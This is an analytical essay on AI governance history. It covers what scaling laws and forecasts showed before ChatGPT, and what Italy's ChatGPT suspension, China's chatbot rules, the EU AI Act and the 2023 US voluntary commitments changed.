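The strongest technical evidence before ChatGPT dates from January 2020. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured each model's loss, meaning how badly it predicted the next piece of text. The loss fell along smooth curves, known as scaling laws, as they increased model size, training data or training compute.

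For compute, the curve has the form L = (k/C)^0.05, where L is the loss, C is the compute and k is a constant. This applies when the developer has enough data and picks the best model size for the budget. Because the exponent is small, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of only 11%. But the relationship held over a hundred-million-fold range of compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it ending, although they noted that it must flatten out eventually.

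They also concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a bigger model and relatively little on more data. This advice led to very large models such as GPT-3, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020.

An official who read this research in 2020 could have inferred that a company with enough money could buy a better model without a scientific breakthrough, and that companies would therefore probably spend heavily on chips. Ben Buchanan, later Biden's AI adviser, told ChinaTalk that he had argued in Foreign Affairs that summer for paying less attention to data and more to computing power. The article's date matters because he gave the interview in late 2025, when it was much easier to say that the theory had been sound. He and his colleagues acted on the theory through the chip controls.

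The scaling laws did not reveal what a better model would be able to do. Loss is an average over a huge range of text, and an 11% drop does not tell anyone whether the model can now write working software or help to grow a virus. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, explained this problem nine months before ChatGPT came out, in a paper intended partly for policymakers. They compared it to the weather, which is harder to predict for a particular day than for a whole season. They gave three examples of abilities that appeared abruptly:

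- Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion managed 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, managed 80%.
- Small versions of DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. The full model, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60%.
- The share of a Google model's programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

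Some of these jumps may look sharper than they were. The full GPT-3 was about 13 times as large as the version that scored 8%, so accuracy may have risen gradually in between. A gradual rise would not have helped officials much, since even the developers could measure an ability only after training a model that had it.

A developer could also release a model without knowing everything it could do. The makers of the computer game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players discovered that with the right inputs they could make it discuss any subject.

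Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had made their research public, and one of them, Jack Clark, was offering in-person tutorials on AI in Congress that only a few aides attended. Washington's difficulty in 2022 was therefore partly a lack of attention.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended a month before ChatGPT's release, so it is a useful record of what well-informed people expected. Its organiser gives the dates as June to October 2022 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. They included experts on dangers such as AI and pandemics, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events.

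The organisers later checked the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025. Their review, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
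| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. A general improvement in AI would raise all four scores together, so the four errors should not be counted as separate mistakes. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So an official could not have corrected the AI forecasts by assuming that such forecasters are always too cautious.

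Surveys of AI researchers show a similar pattern, followed by a sudden change in their forecasts. Between June and August 2022, 738 researchers who had recently published at leading conferences answered AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a response rate of 17%. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by about 2060. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated the exercise in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers, and the date moved to 2047.

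*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the expected date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared between the last two surveys and probably account for much of the 13-year change. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier move in the opposite direction among some researchers. When people who had answered the 2016 survey were asked again in 2019, their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

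However, the wording of the question changed the answers even more than ChatGPT did. In 2023, half the researchers gave the years by which they thought machines had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do every task, and their forecast reached 50% after 17 years. The others gave the probability for particular years, and their forecast reached 50% after 34 years. A separate group estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is almost the same thing, and their answer was 2116. An official could have used the same survey to justify preparing for 2040 or for the next century.

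Some less famous results from the surveys were more useful for policy. The 2022 respondents collectively gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2029. Forty-eight percent of them put the chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction, at 10% or more, while a quarter put it at zero. AI Impacts published the finding on extremely bad effects in August 2022, so officials could have read it before ChatGPT was released. The 2023 survey closed six days before Biden signed his executive order, too late to influence it.

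### Forecasts made after 2023

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored a later set of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Todd was among those who underestimated AI progress. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and that by October it had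 solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Most of these forecasts date from 2025, so they provide little direct evidence of what an official could have known in 2022. But they make the earlier mistakes easier to forgive, because people who had watched two or three more years of rapid progress still expected too little. Todd also found that forecasters were right on a point important to governments, that AI would not yet have large effects on national income or employment.

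*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast progress that Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write, was an exception to the general pattern. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), they estimated that the measurable parts of the scenario were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. The scenario was too fast but still more accurate than most of the forecasts Todd reviewed.

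On this evidence, some people had by 2022 correctly foreseen the direction of AI and why it would keep improving, but hardly any of the recorded forecasts got the speed right.

### The gap in the EU's draft law

The European Union's main oversight was different because officials could have avoided it without a forecast. They had started early, bringing together 52 academics, computer scientists and lawyers in 2018 to advise them on AI. The group produced 33 recommendations the following year, and a committee of the European Parliament held nearly 50 hearings and meetings. In 2020, the year the scaling laws and GPT-3 were published, EU policymakers decided to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Margrethe Vestager called the policy "future-proof" when the Commission published its draft in April 2021.

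Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised the European Commission, sent back 20 pages of comments on a draft of its proposal. He told reporters, in an account carried by Deccan Herald, that the strict rules covered only a list of high-risk applications, and "the list excluded ChatGPT and most AI systems". Tudorache, later a lead negotiator for the European Parliament, also argued before ChatGPT's release that the law had to cover general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member governments, had only just accepted this when ChatGPT appeared, 19 months after the Commission published its proposal. Tudorache said the chatbot had revealed a "blind spot".

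Hindsight can make this story look too simple. Russell's account of his 2021 comments dates from late 2023, and he cannot have mentioned ChatGPT in them because it did not yet exist. The Commission had heard from thousands of experts, and many of them no doubt wanted other changes. The decision to regulate uses was not foolish either. Officials reasoned that AI was neither good nor bad in itself and that its effects depended on how people applied it. That is still a sensible approach to software for sorting job applications.

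Even so, the EU deserves more blame for this gap than for failing to predict ChatGPT. Officials could have checked Russell's objection against their own list without deciding whether he was right about the future of AI. GPT-3 was already available to some developers, and it had no single purpose that would put it on or off the list. The Commission could have required suppliers of such models to give basic safety information to companies building products on them, which would have made sense even if chatbots had never become widely used.

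The Council acted on the same concern as the warning before the public had heard of ChatGPT, but it acted late, and governments still disagreed about what the rules should require. Svenja Hahn, another member of the Parliament who worked on the law, said that lawmakers would "always be lagging behind the speed of technology". That may be true of detailed technical rules, but it does not explain why the first draft left out a type of model that already existed.

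### The problem of whom to believe

Officials in 2022 had no easy way to tell whose forecasts about AI were reliable. Superforecasters had the best general record, but they underestimated AI progress more than specialists did. Across all 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute checked, the two groups were about equally accurate, despite the specialists' expertise.

The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so short-term accuracy gave almost no indication of whose long-term fears were reasonable. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster in the tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. Officials had no good way to choose between these estimates, which differed by a factor of about eight.

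Company leaders' predictions were fairly accurate in Todd's review, and he suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that anything the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. But he worked this out in 2026, once the results were known. Officials in 2023 had good reason to be suspicious of predictions from people who were using them to raise money.

The usual signs of credibility could be misleading, as a disagreement in 2025 shows. That July, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon make major mathematical breakthroughs. Gary Marcus, the scientist who had testified beside Altman in 2023, called this "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but a careful senator would probably have trusted Marcus, the independent academic, over a former technology executive.

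Instead of relying on experts, officials could have extended the existing trend. In the tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that did this, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that never happened. For AI, assuming no change would have been a serious mistake. By extending the trend, officials could have predicted larger and generally better models, but not when one would become dangerous. Choosing the right trend was also difficult. Todd says he was too cautious in early 2025 because he could not tell whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last.

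After GPT-4's release in March 2023, officials no longer needed a theory to see that models were improving quickly, because they could compare it with the previous model themselves. Thousands of researchers were revising their expectations for the same reason. A government that ignored general-purpose models in November 2023 therefore had a much weaker excuse than one that had overlooked them in April 2021.

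### Acting without a confident forecast

How much a government needed to know depended on the measure it was considering. Suppose a measure costs the same however fast AI progresses, but prevents harm only if progress is fast. It is worth adopting if the probability of fast progress is greater than the cost divided by the harm prevented.

In the tournament, the average probability of fast progress was 9.7% among superforecasters and 24.6% among experts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reporting duty costs 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm if progress were fast. It is worthwhile if the chance of fast progress is above 5%, so both groups' forecasts would justify it. A licensing system that costs 15 units and would prevent 100 needs a chance above 15%, so only the experts' forecast would justify it. The government would therefore have to decide which group to believe before introducing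 licences, but not before requiring reports.

The real calculation was harder because the tournament's percentages refer to test scores, and a model can do well in a mathematics competition without being dangerous. The benefits are also uncertain. But the example shows why the experts' disagreement could not excuse every kind of inaction. Officials had the best excuse when they declined to adopt the most burdensome measures.

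One reasonable objection to acting on small probabilities is that many technologies have a 5% or 10% chance of becoming very important, and a government can't prepare for all of them. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan for ChinaTalk, pointed out that people are always claiming something will be the next big thing. Buchanan recalled his colleague Jason Matheny asking whether the White House could find ten more opportunities like the chip controls. They did something similar for biology, but Buchanan knew of nothing else that would have had as large an effect.

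Senior officials also had little time to spare in 2021 and 2022, when they were dealing with the pandemic, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine. This is a fair defence of governments that paid little attention to AI before ChatGPT. It is less persuasive for the second half of 2023, when presidents and prime ministers were giving speeches about AI and had staff working on it full time.

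## What binding rules changed in Italy, China and the EU

Italy's order against ChatGPT is the best-studied binding measure of 2023, because Italy suddenly lost access while its neighbours kept it. China's rules affected a much larger market, but their effects are harder to isolate because they applied to every public chatbot in the mainland at once. In the EU, companies changed several products because of existing privacy law, while the AI Act became binding only later.

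### What OpenAI did to get back into Italy

On 20 March 2023, a software fault at OpenAI let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. The fault could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. On 30 March, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order, and OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

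On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records the conditions and OpenAI's replies. The table combines overlapping conditions.

| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it uses personal data for training | 30 April 2023 | Published a privacy policy and help pages, with links at login and registration |
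| Let people object to this use, including those who had never used ChatGPT | 30 April | Added online forms |
| Correct false statements about people, or delete the data if correction was impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests, but was still researching how to make corrections |
| Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest" as the basis |
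| Ask users' ages | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age |
| Propose a way to verify ages, for use by 30 September | 31 May | Listed options in May and chose an outside company, Yoti, in September |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed an interview and advertisements in newspapers without prior agreement |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI also gave the new information to people across Europe and, in some cases, to users outside it, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

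OpenAI made real changes, but they were uneven. A child could still get past the first age check by typing a false date of birth. One of Yoti's methods estimated age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years, which is large for an age limit of 13. OpenAI could not promise to correct false statements about people, although inaccuracy was one of the Garante's original complaints. OpenAI and the Garante also argued for months about the information campaign, which the Garante thought was too small to reach the people whose data OpenAI had probably used.

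The order probably brought these changes forward and made them more extensive. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have made them voluntarily. OpenAI met most of the conditions within three weeks of receiving them, which supports this, and it is hard to see why it would have bought newspaper space in Italy without the order. However, the company told the Garante that it had first drafted its assessment of ChatGPT's privacy risks on 24 February, five weeks before the order, so some compliance work was already under way.

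None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain a model or delay the next one. The right to object could reduce the data available for future training, but the Garante let the company keep training on conversations from users who did not opt out.

### A fine that did not last

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT's return. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign across Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. It repeated its earlier findings on privacy notices, the legal basis for training and age checks. It also found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to it or carried out the campaign ordered in 2023.

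Italy's data protection authority said it considered OpenAI's cooperation when setting the fine (Garante Privacy, *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation*, 2024).

On 18 March 2026 the city's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the Garante's whole decision. The judge ruled only on the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante was the wrong authority. Once a company has its main establishment in an EU country, that country's regulator normally takes the lead, an arrangement known as the "one-stop shop". The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had already opened its case for a fine by then, but did not decide it until November.

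The Garante had sent Ireland the violations that were still continuing and kept those it considered complete before February 2024. The judge rejected this division, relying on a 2019 opinion from the board of European privacy regulators, under which any case still awaiting a final decision moves to the new lead authority. The judge also thought it illogical to decide what kind of violation had occurred before deciding who had the power to investigate it.

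*Establish, Then Escape?* disputes this, questioning whether Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. If it cannot, a company could launch a product from outside the EU, break the rules, and then open a European office before any regulator reached a decision. The Italian regulator would then lose its power to punish the violation, and no other regulator would gain that power.

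The judgment did not clear OpenAI of the violations, and it did not affect the 2023 suspension because OpenAI had challenged only the later decision. That temporary order had changed ChatGPT more than the slower formal case did. The judge noted that national regulators may take urgent provisional measures even when another country's regulator has the lead. But the fine had been the only final penalty in Europe for ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, although regulators in Spain, France, Poland and Germany had also opened investigations.

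### How researchers measured the suspension

The suspension gave economists a natural experiment because it was outside their control and affected one group but not a similar one. They studied it using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in the other.

Suppose Italian programmers averaged 50 contributions a week before the suspension and 48 during it, while French programmers went from 40 to 43 over the same weeks. Something else, perhaps a deadline or the end of a holiday, was increasing everyone's work, so without the suspension Italians might also have gained 3. The estimated effect is therefore (48 − 50) − (43 − 40) = −5 contributions a week.

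The comparison is valid only if the two groups would likely have changed by the same amount without the suspension, even if they started at different levels. Researchers cannot observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together before the suspension and whether the method finds a false effect at a time when nothing happened.

All the studies of programmers below use GitHub, a website where people store and share code.

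| Study | Compared | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France | Two business days before and after, then later days | Software releases by users with a listed organisation fell by about half for two days |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four workdays before and after | No significant overall change in output; a temporary rise among less experienced users |
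| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Code contributions fell by 6.4% during the suspension |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, 2023 | 228 Italian firms and 228 similar firms elsewhere in Europe | The four weeks of the suspension | Shares of the firms most exposed to AI did about 9% worse |

### What happened to programmers

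*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), written three weeks after the order, reported that Italian developers' output had fallen by around 50% for two business days. This figure refers to the chance that a user would publish a software release, a finished version for others to install. Only about 2.4% of users in the affected group published one on a given day, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity and code contributions did not change significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure. The drop in releases disappeared over the next three business days.

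In 2024 the same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced this study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. It found no significant change in overall output, though Italian users closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests). Experienced users had no systematic loss of output, apart from some small declines in routine work. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

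The economists suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing down beginners, who find errors harder to spot. They also accept that the tool may simply have been a distraction. They measure experience crudely, by whether someone opened a GitHub account before 2017, so a skilled programmer with a newer account counts as a beginner. But they found no similar pattern when they applied the same method to the previous weeks and to the week before Easter in 2022, which makes a seasonal explanation less likely.

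*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) criticised the four-day window as too short for software projects, which go through cycles of design, writing and testing. Over the full suspension, it found that code contributions fell by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. It also found that ChatGPT helped beginners' productivity most, nearly the opposite of the 2024 result. Both could be true if beginners worked better without ChatGPT for a couple of days and then got stuck. The studies also measured output differently, as Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues recorded how much.

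They also report that restoring ChatGPT increased "knowledge sharing", such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%, but this result is harder to interpret. Their equation compares activity after the restoration with activity in the weeks before the suspension, when Italians also had ChatGPT. If access were the only cause, activity should have returned to its old level instead of rising above it. Publicity may have brought ChatGPT new Italian users, or Italian projects may have been changing for other reasons.

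The suspension also did not cut off all access to generative AI. Searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, rose in Italy within days, and programmers could still use GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot. The studies therefore probably understate the effect of losing all such tools. However, one alternative that Kreitmeir and Raschky list as still available, Google's chatbot Bard, did not launch in the EU until July 2023.

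The longer study is the better guide to a four-week loss of access. A fall of about 6% is plausible, but the estimates vary too much with the measure and the window to support a precise figure. The early claim that output halved should not be used, because the economists withdrew it in favour of a study that did not find that drop.

### What happened to companies and analysts

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared the share price of each Italian firm with that of a firm of similar size, profitability and industry elsewhere in the EU or in Britain. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn in future. In the industries most exposed to generative AI, such as information and professional services, Italian firms did 8.7% worse than their counterparts abroad. Other ways of measuring exposure gave figures between 6.8%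 and 9.2%. Younger and smaller firms also did worse than older and larger ones.

This does not mean the order cost the Italian economy 9%. The researchers found no significant effect on the Italian stock market as a whole, perhaps because some established firms gained when potential rivals lost a cheap tool. The researchers also gave large companies more weight, so a few could have strongly influenced the result.

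The paper's appendix shows that the exposed firms' shares did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. If investors had been reacting only to a month without the chatbot, most of the loss should have disappeared. They may have concluded that Italy was likely to restrict AI again. In that case, the 9% loss partly reflects fear of future regulation, which a short suspension can cause even if it does little direct damage.

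The evidence on financial analysts is tighter because the researchers could compare people studying the same company. The sample included 177 analysts covering 112 Italian firms. About a third of the analysts were based in Italy, and the researchers used the country codes of office telephones to identify who had lost access. Analysts in Italy became less likely than those abroad to issue a forecast in a given month. The published article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), also found that Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text and that forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares widened too, a sign that investors had less reliable information.

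All four studies measure the harm from losing ChatGPT or, for beginners, a surprising benefit. None estimates the value of what Italians gained, such as the right to keep their conversations out of training data, so the studies cannot settle whether the Garante's order was worthwhile. They do show that a sudden suspension harmed people who had done nothing wrong, which is a reason to give a company a deadline first when the danger is not urgent.

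### China's filing system

China's clearance requirement probably determined when companies opened their chatbots to the public. Baidu, the country's largest search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but at first admitted only invited users. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, 16 days after the interim measures took effect. Several rivals, including SenseTime and Zhipu, opened theirs at about the same time, and they are unlikely to have all finished their products in the same week.

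It is less clear how long the rules delayed public access. Baidu could use the five and a half months to improve Ernie Bot, and it might have kept a waiting list for part of that period even without the rules. Difference-in-differences can't isolate the delay, because every company offering a public chatbot in mainland China faced the same system. ChatGPT was also unavailable, so Chinese users had few legal alternatives while they waited.

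The system let hundreds of services onto the market. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, counted 302 registered generative AI services by the end of 2024, of which 238 were registered that year and 64 earlier. The count covers services rather than frontier models, and many were specialised products. The regulator did not publish a matching list of refusals, so the totals don't show how strict it was. They also don't show how many companies gave up before applying.

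A Chinese technical standard of February 2024 required companies to test their models on a set of questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. On a separate set of acceptable questions, it could refuse no more than 5%. Without the second limit, a company could pass by blocking every question that mentioned politics. The standard also required companies to reject any source of training data if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful. China's content rules therefore affected training, even though they formally applied only to public services.

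China's content rules did not prevent Chinese companies from building strong models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on difficult mathematics and programming tests. R1 still avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, which makes it hard to argue that political censorship and technical ability are incompatible. But R1 might have been better or appeared earlier without the rules. American chip controls also restricted Chinese companies during this period, so their progress does not show the effect of the content rules alone.

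### Why China narrowed its draft

The Cyberspace Administration's first draft, published on 11 April 2023, would have been much harder to obey. It covered research and required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. If a model produced prohibited content, the provider had three months to retrain it so that it would not do so again. Chinese companies and scholars pointed out during the consultation that no developer could promise accurate data or full prevention of repeat violations for a model trained on much of the internet.

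The final version required providers to take effective steps to improve the quality of their data and dropped the three-month deadline. The regulator had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies, including the ministries for science and industry, also signed the final measures. Their job was partly to help Chinese companies catch up with American ones, and the text now included a promise to give equal weight to development and security.

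Officials probably exempted research because they wanted to control what the public saw without slowing the laboratories. The exemption does not prove that the government cared only about censorship. A model that only its developers can use poses little risk to content control, but an official worried about a model escaping control or helping to design a weapon would have had much less reason to exempt internal work.

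### European delays came mostly from privacy law

Europeans also waited longer for some products. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but to users in the EU only on 13 July. The Irish privacy regulator had said in June that Google had not given it enough information. The AI Act cannot have required this delay, because negotiators were still writing it.

Later disputes affected training more directly. In June 2024, under pressure from the Irish regulator, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. By the time it resumed in May 2025, Meta had added clearer notices, easier ways to object, and measures to remove identifying details, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The regulator also took X to court in August 2024 for using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to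 stop permanently.

In both cases a binding law changed the data used to train a model, but neither case shows that the model became safer or less capable, because both companies had vast amounts of other data.

### What companies did because of the AI Act

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A month earlier, the European Commission had published a code of practice that companies could sign to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers of the most capable models must assess severe risks, describe their safety measures to the Commission and report serious incidents.

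This part of European law comes closest to regulating frontier development. But a signature shows only what a company has agreed to do, and several signatories had published their own safety policies before the code existed. Crediting the Act with a change would require evidence of a test they would not have run, or a safeguard they would not have added, without the Act.

The Act's labelling rule changes products more visibly by requiring providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, images, sound and video, in a way that software can detect. This duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) reported that negotiators agreed in May 2026 to change how parts of the Act apply.

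Text is hard to mark because a hidden label is lost when someone copies the words. One solution is a statistical watermark. Each time the model chooses a word, a secret key divides the possible words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 should come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, and would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 times. The method works poorly on short answers, and rewriting the text can weaken the mark.

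The legal deadline gave companies a strong reason to adopt such marks by 2026, but Google had already begun to watermark text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024. Google may have been preparing for the law, or it may have wanted to recognise its own output for other reasons, such as keeping it out of future training data. The Act's effect is easier to establish for a company that first added a watermark just before the deadline, especially if it did so only in Europe.

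### Why these comparisons say little about frontier models

A study can measure what Italians lost when they couldn't use ChatGPT by comparing them with the French, who still could. This works because a company can switch off access in one country. The same comparison fails for changes to a model's design, because a company usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so the French would get the changed model too.

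Suppose a European rule had led OpenAI to train a weaker model, and this cut programmers' output by 5 contributions a week everywhere. In the earlier example, Italians would fall from 50 to 45 and the French from 40 to 35. The estimated effect would be (45 − 50) − (35 − 40) = 0, even though the rule had changed the model for everyone. The method would also fail to detect a rule that made the model safer in every country.

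The Italian order is also a poor test of whether regulation can slow frontier development. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, and the suspension lasted four weeks. The Garante did not ask OpenAI to change its plans for larger models, and briefly losing one national market gave the company little reason to change them. To find out whether a stricter or longer measure would have had more influence, researchers would need the companies' own records, for example of training runs they cancelled or safety tests they added because of a particular law.

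A company can also respond to a regional rule by keeping a finished model out of the region. In September 2024 Meta published the weights of versions of its Llama 3.2 model that could interpret images, but their licence excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta had announced that it would withhold such models from the EU, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation.

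## What voluntary commitments and safety institutes changed

The voluntary commitments of July 2023 dealt directly with frontier models, unlike most of the binding rules adopted that year. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

### The eight promises

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out what the companies agreed to do:

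1. test major new models themselves and have outsiders test them, for dangers such as help with weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to show that sound and images came from AI;
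6. publish reports on what new models can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build advanced AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The last promise was something the companies hoped to do anyway. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, so a company could release a weaker model without the promised testing. In the September version, a new model was instead compared with the same company's best existing one.

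Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, recalled that the companies proposed commitments and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asked for more. According to an account in the Deccan Herald, he called this method "brilliant" because officials working alone might have proposed impractical ideas.

The drawback of asking companies what they can do is that they tend to offer what they already do, such as outside testing. If the drafting produced anything new, it probably came from Raimondo's request for more. Comparing Microsoft's first proposal with the final text would show how much she obtained, but Smith's account does not include that detail.

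The voluntary commitments announced by the White House did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable, as the Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), published by PBS, noted on the day of the announcement. The administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered the same subjects.

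The pledges outlasted Biden's executive order. In late 2024, FedScoop asked the 16 signatories whether they would continue with them (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Inflection and Scale AI said they would, Nvidia said its position had not changed, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check. It turns the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the pledge. The promise on model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff had access.

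Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 and settled the rest with their colleagues. A company got a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator.

The average score was 52% in the published abstract and 53% in another version. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

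| Promise | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that made no such models got the points automatically; the eight that did averaged 84% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, and none met all three indicators |

Protecting weights matters because a thief who copies them gets the whole model, but the 17% measures only what companies disclosed about that protection. Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything, and a company may protect its weights well while saying little about how, since details could help an attacker. Secrecy is only a partial excuse, because at least one company had publicly met each of the three indicators. The others could probably have said more.

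Other scores were generous. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

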